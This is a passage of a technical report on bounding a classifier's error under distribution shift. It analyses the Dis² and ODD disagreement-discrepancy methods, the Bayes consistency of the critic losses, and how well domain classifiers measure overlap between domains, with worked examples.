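Suppose the critic can assign any class to any input, and the analyst knows both densities. Disagreeing with ĥ at an input x adds p_T(x) to the target disagreement and p_S(x) to the source disagreement, so it changes the discrepancy by p_T(x) − p_S(x). The critic that maximizes the discrepancy therefore disagrees with ĥ wherever the target density is higher than the source density, and agrees wherever it is lower.

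Its discrepancy is the total of p_T(x) − p_S(x) over all inputs where this difference is positive. That total is the total variation distance (TV) between the domains, which is the largest amount by which the probability of any set of inputs can differ between them. Leaving out the concentration term, the bound becomes

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + TV

This holds for any true labelling that is the same in both domains. The rise in ĥ's error is the difference between the domains in the probability of the set of inputs ĥ gets wrong, so it cannot exceed TV. Rosenfeld and Garg accordingly note that their assumption is meaningful only when the set of critics is restricted.

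This makes the limit safe, but its second term no longer depends on ĥ. TV measures how far the inputs have moved, and it is the same whether ĥ gets every new input right or every one wrong. Suppose ĥ misclassifies 5% of patches at both the old hospital and the new one, but a domain classifier can identify the hospital 95% of the time on an equal mix of patches. The best possible domain classifier is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, so TV is at least 0.90 and the limit is at least 5% + 90% = 95%, although the error is still 5%. With a perfect critic, Dis² would be as uninformative here as the older bounds. It gives useful limits because its critics are linear and cannot use every difference between the hospitals.

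Mishra and Liu call the Dis² objective unstable in the overlap because agreeing and disagreeing can give the same discrepancy there. For the exact objective, the two choices tie only where the two densities are equal, which is often just a thin boundary, and one choice is strictly better everywhere else in the overlap.

The preference can still be too weak to show up in a sample. Suppose the analyst expects 52 patches of some kind from the new hospital and 48 from the old one. The perfect critic disagrees on them, but in about a third of samples the old hospital supplies more by chance, and a critic fitted to such a sample would do better to agree. Finite samples therefore do cause some instability near the boundary.

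### Where the Dis² loss stops disagreeing

Marchant and colleagues ask whether the surrogate loss that trains the critic is Bayes consistent, meaning that any sequence of critics that brings the loss towards its lowest possible value also brings the discrepancy towards its highest. This is a minimum requirement, because the definition allows unlimited data and critics of any shape. If a loss is not consistent, minimising it may not maximise the discrepancy even under these ideal conditions. A consistent loss may still do badly with a linear critic and 5,000 patches. Marchant and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that nobody has yet proved the stronger property, which accounts for the restricted set of critics, for the deep networks people use.

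An unrestricted critic can minimise its expected loss separately at each input. Take an input x and K classes, and let u be the critic's logit for ĥ's class minus its logit for each of the others, which are all equal at the minimum. Without constants in front, the Dis² loss at x is

p_S(x) · log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−u)) + p_T(x) · log(1 + e^u)

The critic agrees with ĥ if the minimum lies at a positive u and disagrees if it lies at a negative one. The loss is convex, so its slope at u = 0 shows which side the minimum is on. That slope is

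p_T(x)/2 − p_S(x) · (K − 1)/K

A positive slope puts the minimum at a negative u, so the critic disagrees only where the density ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x) is above 2(K − 1)/K. Marchant and colleagues write this condition in terms of the inverse ratio, as p_S/p_T below K/(2K − 2). The threshold on p_T/p_S is 1 for two classes, which is correct. It rises to 1.33 for three classes and 1.8 for ten, and approaches 2 as the number of classes grows.

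The cross-entropy half of the loss compares ĥ's class with all the others combined, while the disagreement logistic loss compares ĥ's logit with the average of the others, as though there were only one other class. With ten classes, an undecided critic gives ĥ's class a probability of 0.1, so cross-entropy pulls the critic towards agreement with a strength of 0.9. The disagreement loss pulls it the other way with a strength of 0.5, so the two balance where the target density is 1.8 times the source density.

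The inconsistency theorem follows from this mismatch. If some share of the inputs has density ratios strictly between 1 and the switching point, a critic that minimises the loss perfectly still achieves less than the largest possible discrepancy. The shortfall is the total of p_T(x) − p_S(x) over those inputs.

Marchant and colleagues prove the same for the loss in Detectron, a test that raises an alarm when critics can disagree with ĥ unusually often. That loss is the average of −log p over every class except ĥ's. It is lowest when the critic spreads its probability evenly over the other classes, so each gets little and ĥ's class can easily remain the most probable. With equal weight on the two domains, the critic disagrees only where the density ratio is above K − 1, which is 9 for ten classes.

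All these switching points depend on the constants that multiply the losses. Doubling the disagreement loss, for example, halves the density ratio at which the critic switches. Rosenfeld and Garg define their losses with a factor of 1/log K on the source and 1/log 2 on the target. With both factors, the switching point for ten classes would be 0.54, so the critic would disagree even on inputs that are almost twice as common in the source as in the target. With only the 1/log 2 factor, it would be 1.25. Multiplying the plain disagreement logistic loss by 2(K − 1)/K would correct this by putting the switching point at exactly 1 for any number of classes.

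### The proposed loss and a gap in its proof

Marchant and colleagues instead propose a different disagreement loss,

−log(1 − p_y)

where p_y is the probability the critic gives to ĥ's class. On the source they keep the cross-entropy, −log p_y. The two losses mirror each other, one pushing p_y towards 1 and the other towards 0, and neither depends on how the critic divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

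At an input x, the expected loss is −p_S(x) · log p_y − p_T(x) · log(1 − p_y), which is smallest at

p_y = p_S(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x))

This is the probability that an input at x came from the source, given equal numbers from each domain. In effect, the critic is now a domain classifier. It puts p_y below one half exactly where the target is denser, which is where the perfect critic disagrees. With two classes, the critic predicts the other class when p_y is below one half, so the loss is Bayes consistent. In the two-class case, the loss is also equivalent to those in Dis² and Detectron.

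Marchant and colleagues state that the loss is consistent for any number of classes, but their proof works only for two. Suppose there are ten classes and an input is twice as common in the target as in the source. The loss is lowest when p_y, the critic's probability for ĥ's class, is 1/3. If the critic divides the other 2/3 evenly among the remaining nine classes, each gets about 0.07, so ĥ's class is still the critic's top choice. The critic then has the lowest possible loss but agrees with ĥ where it should disagree, so the loss is not consistent. The proof misses this case because it assumes that the most probable class always has a probability above one half.

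Still, some critics that minimise the new loss also reach the largest discrepancy, whereas no critic that minimises the Dis² loss does so if any inputs fall between 1 and the switching point. But if the critic spreads the remaining probability evenly, the new loss switches at K − 1, as Detectron's does.

Training probably tends towards the better outcome. On target inputs, the new loss raises each rival class's logit in proportion to the probability that class already has, so a leading rival pulls further ahead, whereas the Dis² loss raises them all equally. An image classifier often has one obvious second choice, such as "dog" for a photo it calls a cat, and the new loss can widen that class's lead over the other rivals. The analyst could also stop an even split from mattering by counting the critic as choosing its most probable alternative class whenever p_y is below one half.

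The proposed loss has the same formula as the D-BAT loss, which reached a lower discrepancy than the Dis² loss when Rosenfeld and Garg compared the two.

### What ODD's weights do to the switching point

ODD multiplies each target input's disagreement loss by a domain classifier's probability that the input came from the target. An ideal domain classifier trained on equal numbers from each domain gives s = w/(1 + w), where w is the density ratio. With two classes, the critic disagrees where the weighted target density exceeds the source density:

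w · w/(1 + w) > 1, or w² > w + 1

The switching point is therefore (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.62. An unrestricted ODD critic agrees with ĥ on every input that is up to 1.62 times as common in the target as in the source.

Agreement and disagreement still conflict after this change, but they now balance at a density ratio of 1.62 instead of 1. ODD therefore moves the boundary to inputs that are more typical of the target, where a critic fitted to a finite sample can still be unstable.

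Mishra and Liu's yes-or-no rule drops target inputs that the domain classifier assigns to the source. This would change nothing for an unrestricted two-class critic, because an ideal domain classifier assigns an input to the source only if it is more common there than in the target, and the Dis² critic already agrees with ĥ on those inputs. The effect comes entirely from the soft weights, which also discount inputs that are somewhat more common in the target.

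With more classes, the weights add to the mismatch in the Dis² loss. The condition for K classes becomes w²/(1 + w) > 2(K − 1)/K, so the switching point for ten classes is w ≈ 2.52.

### One shift worked through

Suppose the source and target are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the source centred on 0 and the target on 1. The density ratio at x is e^(x − 0.5), so every critic here agrees with ĥ up to some cut-off and disagrees beyond it. The numbers below were calculated for this report from the switching points and the normal distribution, and do not appear in any of the three papers. They assume unrestricted critics, unlimited data and no constants in front of the losses.

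| Critic | Switching density ratio | Cut-off x | Source disagreement | Target disagreement | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.383 |
| Dis² loss, 10 classes | 1.80 | 1.09 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.327 |
| ODD, 2 classes | 1.62 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.344 |
| ODD weights on the Dis² loss, 10 classes | 2.52 | 1.42 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.259 |

With two classes, the Dis² loss gives the perfect critic, but with ten it loses 0.056 of the discrepancy, more than ODD loses with two. With ten classes, the proposed loss could give anything from 0.041 to 0.383, depending on how the critic divides the remaining probability.

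Whether a smaller discrepancy is an improvement depends on where ĥ makes its mistakes. The next table shows each discrepancy plus ĥ's source error in two cases. In the first, ĥ is wrong on 5% of inputs in both domains. In the second, it is wrong on every input above 1, which make up 16% of source inputs and 50% of target inputs.

| Critic | Limit when the true target error is 5% | Limit when the true target error is 50% |
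|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 43% | 54% |
| Dis² loss, 10 classes | 38% | 49% |
| ODD, 2 classes | 39% | 50.3% |
| ODD weights on the Dis² loss, 10 classes | 31% | 42% |

In the first case, every limit is valid but far above the true error, so the smallest is the most useful. In the second case, the smallest limit is 8 points below the true error, the limit from the Dis² loss is also too low, and ODD's is barely high enough. The analyst sees the same unlabelled inputs in both cases.

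This example also shows that the inconsistency theorem of Marchant and colleagues overstates the guaranteed shortfall. For the inputs with density ratios between 1.25 and 1.32, the printed theorem implies that the ten-class Dis² critic falls at least 0.45 short of the perfect one, which is more than the perfect critic's whole discrepancy. The proof replaces an average over a whole domain with an average over the selected inputs, but does not multiply by the probability of those inputs. Restoring that factor makes the guaranteed shortfall smaller but still above zero, so the conclusion that the Dis² loss is inconsistent still holds.

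### Why both complaints can be true

Mishra and Liu object to maximizing the discrepancy, because even a perfect critic contradicts ĥ on inputs that are well represented in the source, and they do not find such a critic believable. Marchant and colleagues accept the largest discrepancy as the goal but object that training with the Dis² loss does not reach it. With ten classes, a critic can fall short of the largest discrepancy and still imply far more error than ĥ makes. For example, the limit is 38% when the true error is 5%.

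Mishra and Liu's observations on synthetic data fit this reading. As the overlap grew, their Dis² critics began to disagree with ĥ on the source, while the ODD critics did not. Moving the two bell curves closer together produces the same pattern without any instability. This table is again calculated from the two-class switching points. Each cell gives the disagreement with ĥ on the source and then on the target.

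| Distance between the centres | Perfect critic | ODD critic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7%, 93% | 5%, 91% |
| 1 | 31%, 69% | 16%, 51% |
| 0.5 | 40%, 60% | 11%, 24% |
| 0.25 | 45%, 55% | 2%, 4% |

When the domains nearly coincide, the perfect critic disagrees with ĥ on about half of each. This gains it only 10 points of discrepancy, but the objective doesn't penalise disagreements that cancel out between the domains. The ODD critic agrees with ĥ almost everywhere and loses most of that gain. The intuition behind ODD is that if ĥ gets 95% of the source right, a classifier that disagrees with it on 45% of the source is a poor candidate for the true labelling. But the bound uses only the difference between the two domains' disagreement rates, which is small for the perfect critic when the domains are close.

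Marchant and colleagues suggest that the inconsistency they found may explain the instabilities that Mishra and Liu reported. But the inconsistency makes critics with more classes disagree too little in the overlap, while Mishra and Liu complain that critics disagree too much there. The inconsistency is also absent from the two-class synthetic data.

The two ways of lowering the limit differ in their justification. ODD relies on the overlap assumption, a claim about ĥ's mistakes that the analyst can accept or dispute in her own case. The reduction from the Dis² loss depends on the number of classes. If a hospital replaced "tumour" and "healthy" with ten finer categories, the switching point would rise from 1 to 1.8. This would lower the limit even if ĥ made exactly as many mistakes as before and nothing about the new hospital justified the change.

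### Larger discrepancies in practice

Marchant and colleagues reran the Dis² experiments with the original code, covering 130 combinations of a shift and a trained model across 11 image datasets. The critics were linear functions of ĥ's logits. Their new loss produced a larger discrepancy than the Dis² loss in almost 80% of cases, which is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹). For classifiers trained with domain-adversarial methods, the true error exceeded the limit 13 times with the Dis² loss and 6 times with the new one. With either loss, the limits failed more often than the permitted rate δ when δ was small, so training the critic better did not fully compensate for false assumptions about the true labelling.

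These results conflict with Rosenfeld and Garg's comparison of the same two formulas, possibly because of rounding error. If the critic gives ĥ's class a probability very close to 1, a computer may round 1 − p_y to zero, and the loss then gives no usable gradient. Marchant and colleagues avoid this by working with logarithms throughout, but neither paper tests whether this explains the difference.

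A second experiment shows the drawback of the larger discrepancies. Marchant and colleagues trained new classifiers on nine datasets and calculated bounds with all three losses, mainly to study deliberately altered targets. They also report results for 17 unaltered shifts.

| Shift | True error | Detectron's loss | Dis² loss | Proposed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos with added frost | 17% | 17% | 27% | 57% |
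| CIFAR-10 photos with altered colour saturation | 9% | 13% | 15% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 photos with altered contrast | 33% | 48% | 94% | 100% |
| Satellite images from later years (2013–15) | 42% | 51% | 71% | 88% |
| Entity13, new subtypes | 47% | 35% | 48% | 44% |
| Average over all 17 shifts | 39% | 47% | 71% | 80% |

The averages in the last row are calculated from the published figures. On these shifts, the proposed loss raised the average limit by 9 points over the Dis² loss but was no safer, since all 17 Dis² limits held and one of the proposed loss's limits, on Entity13, was too low. Detectron's loss gave the closest limits on average, but it was clearly too low on five shifts. Marchant and colleagues warn against reading much into single rows, because they ran each case only once and several steps involve chance.

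The inconsistency theorem probably explains only part of the gap between the losses. For frosted photos, the two limits are 30 points apart. With ten classes, the Dis² loss misses only inputs with density ratios between 1 and 1.8, and the resulting shortfall is at most 0.44 times the target probability of those inputs. An unrestricted critic could therefore fall 30 points short only if at least about two-thirds of the frosted photos were in that range. The gap probably also depends on how each loss affects the training of a linear critic, which Bayes consistency does not address.

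For an alarm such as Detectron, a larger discrepancy does not have the same drawback. The test compares target batches with source batches, so a loss that raised disagreement equally on both would not improve detection. Marchant and colleagues tested their loss on the heart disease records, using five levels of severity as the classes because the old and new losses are the same when there are only two classes. Their critics were XGBoost models, which combine many small decision trees, and they repeated each test 500 times.

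They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen shifted batch a higher score than an unshifted one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Patients in the batch | Detectron's loss | Proposed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The confidence intervals do not overlap at any batch size. With the new loss, 20 patients were almost as informative as 50 were with the old loss.

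## How well does a domain classifier measure overlap?

ODD's switching point of 1.62 assumes a domain classifier that gives the exact probability that an input came from the target. In practice, a small network estimates this probability, s(x), from samples. The estimate determines how much target disagreement ODD discounts, so a bad estimate can make the limit on ĥ's error too loose or too low.

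### From a probability to a density ratio

Suppose the domain classifier trains on n_S source inputs and n_T target inputs. By Bayes' rule, the ideal probability that an input at x came from the target is

s(x) = n_T·p_T(x) / (n_T·p_T(x) + n_S·p_S(x))

Dividing s(x) by 1 − s(x) and rearranging gives the density ratio:

p_T(x)/p_S(x) = s(x)/(1 − s(x)) · n_S/n_T

The first factor is the odds that the input came from the target, and the second corrects for unequal sample sizes. The formula works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that 30% of the inputs it scores at 0.30 come from the target.

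Suppose the analyst has 5,000 patches from the old hospitals and 500 from the new one, and a calibrated domain classifier scores a patch at 0.30. The odds are 0.43, and multiplying by 10 to correct for the unequal sample sizes gives a density ratio of 4.3. Such patches are over four times as common at the new hospital, even though this patch more likely came from an old hospital. With equal sample sizes, it would score 0.81. The weight in ODD should be 0.81, because a weight of 0.30 would treat the patch as typical of the old hospitals. Mishra and Liu balance the samples, which here would leave out 4,500 old patches. The analyst could instead train on all the patches and correct the score afterwards.

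Researchers first used domain classifiers to measure the difference between two domains as a whole. Ben-David and colleagues approximated their measure of divergence from a domain classifier's error rate, using 2(1 − 2 × error rate), which became known as the proxy A-distance. It is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is perfect. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) studied a test based on the same idea, which they trace back to 2003. If two samples come from the same distribution, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart should be close to 50% on held-out data. With 1,000 held-out inputs, an accuracy above about 52.6% is evidence of a difference at the 5% level.

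A domain classifier's probabilities for individual inputs show where the domains overlap, which a single accuracy figure does not. Statisticians have converted such probabilities into density ratios since at least 1998. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) shows that each loss in a broad family for fitting density ratios corresponds to a classification loss, so ordinary classification software can fit them. When inputs fall into a few categories, an analyst can just count how often each one occurs. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) describes classification as a standard approach for continuous or high-dimensional inputs, where counting fails.

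### Inputs that are rare in both domains

ODD's theorem defines the overlap by a density threshold, α, but ODD takes its training weights from the domain classifier, which can estimate only the ratio of the two domains' densities.

Suppose α is 5% and patches come in distinct kinds, so that the density of a kind is its share of all patches. Fatty tissue makes up 10% of patches at the old hospital and 70% at the new one. Both shares exceed 5%, so the theorem leaves out any disagreement on fatty patches. But these patches are seven times as common at the new hospital, so s(x) is 7/8 and the training loss keeps about 88% of their weight. Folded tissue makes up 0.1% of patches at each hospital. Its share is below 5%, which puts it outside the overlap set, but s(x) is 0.5, so training halves its weight.

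Mishra and Liu trust ĥ in the overlap because it learned from many labelled examples there. That argument needs a density threshold, and it does not apply to folded tissue, which was rare in ĥ's training data. But the bound depends on how much error the shift can add, which the density ratio indicates better. If ĥ gets every folded patch wrong, those mistakes add 0.1 points to its error at both hospitals, so the shift does not raise its error. Its error rises by 60 points if it gets every fatty patch wrong. If the overlap set contained only inputs that are no more common in the target than in the source, the overlap assumption would hold for any labelling shared by both domains, however badly ĥ had learned.

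The ratio is hard to estimate for rare inputs. Only about five of the 5,000 patches from each hospital would show folded tissue. If ten turn up in total, chance alone produces a split of 8 to 2 or wider about one time in nine. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean either that the two hospitals supply equal numbers or that the network had too few examples to learn from.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they compare treated and untreated patients. Their counterpart to s(x) is the propensity score, the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives the treatment. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* that a patient can have a moderate propensity score and still be unlike anyone in the study. Their method first finds the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the data. It then keeps only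 the patients in that region whose probability of belonging to each group is above a minimum. ODD could use the first step and discount disagreement only inside such a region.

*Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes a stricter criterion that requires each treated patient to lie between untreated patients, so that the patient's outcome without treatment can be estimated by interpolation. According to the paper, this is hard to satisfy when patients are compared on more than a few characteristics.

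### Why many features leave little overlap

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, examined strict overlap, which requires s(x) to lie between η and 1 − η for every input, for some fixed η above zero. With equal group sizes and η = 0.1, no input may be more than nine times as common in one group as in the other. Two bell curves of equal width but different centres violate strict overlap for any η, because the density ratio grows without limit in the tails.

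The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of features grows, because many small differences together can reveal where an input came from. Suppose there are p uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups are equal in size. D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap, the average difference between the groups' means can be at most

√(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p

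For η = 0.1, the limit is 2.7 standard deviations with one feature, 0.27 with 100 and 0.08 with 1,000. A new stain that moves each of 1,000 such features by 0.1 standard deviations therefore violates the condition. If the features are strongly correlated, so that most of their variation lies in a few directions, the limit shrinks more slowly as features are added, or not at all.

The accuracy of the best possible domain classifier also puts an upper bound on the overlap. If that classifier is right with probability A, the share of inputs with s(x) between η and 1 − η is at most (1 − A)/η. The table applies this formula to three accuracies.

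| Accuracy of the best domain classifier | Largest share with s(x) from 0.1 to 0.9 | Largest share with s(x) from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 100% | 97% |
| 95% | 50% | 17% |
| 99% | 10% | 3% |

If any two hospitals are as easy to tell apart as the pathology results suggest (93–99% accuracy), ODD would discount little and its limit would be close to that of Dis². Mishra and Liu's domain classifiers averaged only 71% on held-out data from a few of their benchmarks. That accuracy is consistent with far more overlap than in the pathology features, though a better classifier might have separated those domains more clearly.

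Using fewer features increases overlap but makes it less plausible that inputs with the same features have the same label in both domains. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) restates a similar tension that D'Amour and colleagues identified. Recording more about patients makes it more plausible that treated and untreated patients with the same records are comparable, but less plausible that such pairs exist. Similarly, a tumour classifier's two logits leave far more overlap than hundreds of features, but two patches with the same logits can differ in stain and in how likely ĥ is to be wrong. Overlap in a short summary guarantees overlap in the full set of features only if the other features carry no further information about which domain an input came from.

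Short summaries make density ratios easier to estimate. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for detecting when an AI agent is failing at a task, uses logistic regression to estimate density ratios for sequences of scores. A few hundred calibration points were enough to keep its false alarms at the chosen rate.

### Overlap that hides mistakes

With labels from both domains, it is possible to check whether ĥ really does equally well on inputs that look alike. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use a domain classifier to build a shared distribution, whose density is high only where both domains are dense:

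shared density ∝ p_S(x)·p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x))

We can't sample from this distribution directly, but we can approximate it by weighting the existing examples. With equal sample sizes, each source example gets weight s(x) and each target example gets 1 − s(x), so an input whose origin is obvious gets almost no weight. ODD weights target inputs by s(x), so it removes 1 − s(x) of each input's weight, the same quantity Cai and colleagues use to represent the shared part.

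They then split the drop in accuracy from source to target into three parts:

1. The drop from the source to the shared distribution, using source labels. This is large if the inputs common to both domains are harder than the average source input.
2. The drop on the shared distribution when target labels replace source labels. This is large if ĥ makes more mistakes on the same kinds of input.
3. The drop from the shared distribution to the target, using target labels. This is large if ĥ does badly on inputs that are rare or absent in the source.

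In one test, Cai and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from census data whether people had jobs. They left education out of the inputs, trained on data from West Virginia and applied the classifier to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the second part accounted for about three-quarters of the drop. Retraining with education included raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, they trained on people aged 25 or under and applied the classifier to everyone. The third part was 17.2 points, and the other two were close to zero.

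They also compared an ordinary network with a domain-adversarial one at classifying land use in satellite images. Both learned from labelled images taken before 2013, and the target images were from 2016 or later. The table gives each part of the drop in percentage points.

| Part of the drop | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs are harder than source inputs | 2.8 | 0.3 |
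| More mistakes on the same kinds of input | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Inputs rare or absent in the source | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

Domain-adversarial training made the features of the two periods more alike, as intended, but accuracy fell almost as much as it had without it. Most of the drop now came from the network making more errors in the later period on images whose features looked the same in both periods.

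This is close to a direct test of ODD's overlap assumption, although Cai and colleagues weight inputs smoothly instead of drawing a boundary around the overlap. The assumption looks reasonable for the ordinary network and false for the domain-adversarial one. If ODD used the domain-adversarial network's features, it would discount disagreement over much of the target, including inputs on which that network had become less accurate.

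Mishra and Liu themselves warn that domain-adversarial training can remove features that distinguish the domains, which increases the apparent overlap and lowers ODD's limit. The lower limit helps if the classifier's target error is low, but it can be too low if the removed features mattered for the target. For this reason, they report results for domain-adversarial networks separately.

A data fault can have a similar effect. In the music streaming data of Leest and colleagues, a pipeline failure put zeros in active users' records. These users then looked just like inactive ones, so a domain classifier would count the two groups as overlapping, even though far fewer of the active users were about to cancel.

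Cai and colleagues' method needs labelled target data, so it can test ODD's assumption on benchmarks but cannot help an analyst who has no labels from the new hospital. Its averages may also hide a group of inputs on which ĥ has become much worse. SHIFT, the method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), looks for such groups. An expert sets the minimum group size and the minimum drop in performance in advance.

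### Overconfident and uninformative domain classifiers

Even when the features preserve the relevant information, the domain classifier can misjudge the overlap, because flexible networks tend to exaggerate the difference between domains on their training samples. Kato and Teshima (2020), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, call this train-loss hacking. The training loss contains one average over source samples and another over target samples. A flexible network can fit the two sets of points separately and push the estimated ratio up at every target point, as if the domains shared no inputs, even when the true ratio is never very large. Capping the network's output does not solve this, because the estimates tend to stick at the cap.

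ODD is vulnerable to this because its algorithm computes the weights on the same samples that trained the domain classifier. Suppose the old and new hospitals supply patches from the same distribution, so every weight should be 0.5. A network that memorises which hospital each patch came from gives every target patch a weight near 1, and the training loss becomes that of Dis². The resulting limit is looser than ODD should give, but no less safe than the one from Dis².

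An uninformative domain classifier is more dangerous. If it gives every input a score of 0.5, ODD halves the target's disagreement loss everywhere. An unrestricted two-class critic then disagrees with ĥ only where the density ratio exceeds 2, however little the domains overlap. With more than two classes, the ratio at which the critic starts to disagree depends on the constants that multiply the losses, but weights of 0.5 always double it.

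The next table gives the critic's discrepancy for two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, assuming an unrestricted two-class critic and unlimited data.

| Distance between the centres | Every weight 1 (overconfident) | Ideal weights | Every weight 0.5 (uninformative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.866 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.344 | 0.307 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.125 | 0.077 |

When the domains are far apart, the weights hardly matter, because nearly all target inputs have density ratios well above 2. This argument does not cover the linear critics that Mishra and Liu use on real data. A straight boundary that disagrees with ĥ on more of the target may also have to disagree with it on some of the source, even if the two are far apart. Suppose moving the boundary adds 10 points of disagreement on the target and 6 on the source. With full weights, the move gains 4 points. With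 weights of 0.5, the target's 10 points count as only 5, so the move loses 1 point. The boundary therefore stays where it is, and the limit is 4 points lower, though there is no overlap to justify the reduction.

Mishra and Liu use a three-layer domain classifier, with each layer as wide as the number of features or logits the classifier receives. They train a new classifier for each combination of dataset, shift and training method until the loss levels off. To see how well such classifiers measure overlap, they also train seven versions on a few datasets, but stop when the loss on held-out data no longer falls.

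The three-layer version's confidence differed from its accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. If that gap were all overconfidence, an input that should score 0.71 would score 0.86, and its density ratio would appear to be 6.1 instead of 2.4. The networks used for the main results had no such early stopping, so they may have been even more overconfident.

The choice of version made little difference to ODD's error estimates. The average calibration gap was 9 points for a linear domain classifier and 19 for a four-layer one, yet the mean absolute error of ODD's predictions was about 12.3 points with either. Across all seven versions, it ranged from 12.2 to 12.8. Mishra and Liu interpret this as robustness. But the error would also vary little if ODD's advantage came mostly from giving target disagreement less weight overall, rather than from identifying where the domains overlap. A comparison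 with Dis² at a constant weight, such as the average of s(x), could separate the two explanations, but Mishra and Liu do not report one.

The ODD paper acknowledges that the weights depend on how the domain classifier is trained and which features it uses. Where ODD's bounds failed slightly more often than δ allows, the paper suggests that the classifier may have overestimated the overlap.

### Calibration and cross-fitting

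The simplest remedy for memorised weights is cross-fitting. The analyst divides her samples into, say, five parts and scores each part with a domain classifier trained on the other four, so that no sample is scored by a classifier that trained on it. Cai and colleagues used three parts for the census data and two for the satellite images. For ODD, this would mean training a few more small networks on stored features, which takes little compute.

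Kato and Teshima change the loss instead. They assume an upper limit on the true density ratio, which need not be tight. Given this limit, one part of the loss cannot be negative on the full distributions, so they count it as zero whenever a sample makes it negative. The network then can't keep lowering its loss by raising the estimated ratio on its training points.

Calibration on held-out data corrects scores that are too extreme. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes how to adjust a classifier's output with a calibration curve, and notes that this is possible even when the classifier has learned a poor density ratio. A calibrated classifier can therefore be a bad measure of overlap. For example, a classifier that scores every input at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on balanced samples, because half of those inputs come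 from the target.

Some further checks need no class labels. Cai and colleagues recommend checking that the average score is about equal to the target's share of the pooled data. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) describes a physics method that scales the density ratios to average 1 over the reference sample (here, the source) and also checks them by reweighting. In the hospital case, the analyst would weight the old patches by their estimated ratios and see whether their features then match those of the new patches. A classifier that scores everything at 0.5 would fail this check whenever the features differ between hospitals, because equal weights leave the old patches unchanged.

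Individual ratios can still be wrong. *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) found that at extreme scores, rounding could turn an estimated density into zero, so the ratio's logarithm was not finite. Working with logarithms throughout fixed this. A single extreme score does limited harm in ODD because its weights cannot exceed 1. Extreme scores matter more if the analyst uses the ratios to estimate ĥ's target error in the overlap, because one huge weight can dominate the estimate.

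None of these remedies helps with domain-adversarial features. If training has removed everything that distinguishes the hospitals, the correct score for every patch is 0.5. A perfect domain classifier would output 0.5 even if ĥ made twice as many mistakes at the new hospital.

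## Is the true labelling milder than the second classifier?

Dis² and ODD both use a critic in place of the true labelling, y*. Apart from unlucky samples, the Dis² bound holds only if, from source to target, ĥ's disagreement with the critic rises at least as much as its disagreement with y*. ODD requires the same outside the overlap. Unlabelled data cannot show whether this condition holds, so the only evidence comes from general arguments and benchmarks with known target labels.

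### Why it might be

The first argument, from Rosenfeld and Garg, is that y* is very unlikely to be the worst of all possible labellings for ĥ, because nobody chose it to make ĥ perform badly. This doesn't show that y* is milder than the critic, which is at best the worst member of a small class, such as the linear functions of ĥ's logits. The true labelling usually lies outside that class, so it can still be worse for ĥ than the critic if the class is too small.

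The second argument, meant to close this gap, is that some linear function of the network's features comes close to y* in both domains. Suppose a linear classifier g is wrong on 2% of source patches and 5% of target patches. Its disagreement with ĥ then differs from ĥ's error by at most 2 points on the source and 5 on the target, so its disagreement discrepancy is at most 7 points below the true rise in error. The ideal critic has the largest discrepancy in the class, so its discrepancy is also at most 7 points below the true rise. If its discrepancy is at least 7 points larger than g's, it does not fall short at all.

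Those 7 points are g's joint error, so even a small λ matters here. The older bounds add λ in full, but in Dis² the ideal critic's disagreement discrepancy may exceed g's by enough to offset it.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested whether such a g exists. They fine-tuned a pre-trained image network on several training domains, froze its features, and retrained only the last linear layer, adding labelled examples from the new domain. On other examples from that domain, the retrained layer was 10–15% more accurate than the best methods that used no labels from it. Its accuracy was usually close to that of a whole network trained on all the domains, though about 5% lower on a few.

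This is good evidence that the features were not the main obstacle, but it only partly supports the assumption behind Dis². The linear classifier was compared with a network trained on target labels, and where that network also makes many mistakes, a linear classifier that matches it can be far from y*. The retrained layer also used all the features, while the main results for Dis² use only the logits. Finally, the result depended on fine-tuning. When Rosenfeld and colleagues retrained a linear layer on the pre-trained network's original features, it did not reliably do well. The pathology classifiers of Vardi and colleagues also use large pre-trained models without fine-tuning. Such models are much stronger now, but an experiment from 2022 does not show that a linear layer suffices for them.

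### Too little freedom or too much

If the second classifier can be any function, the assumption is safe but the bound is useless, because the classifier's discrepancy then depends only on how far the input distribution has shifted.

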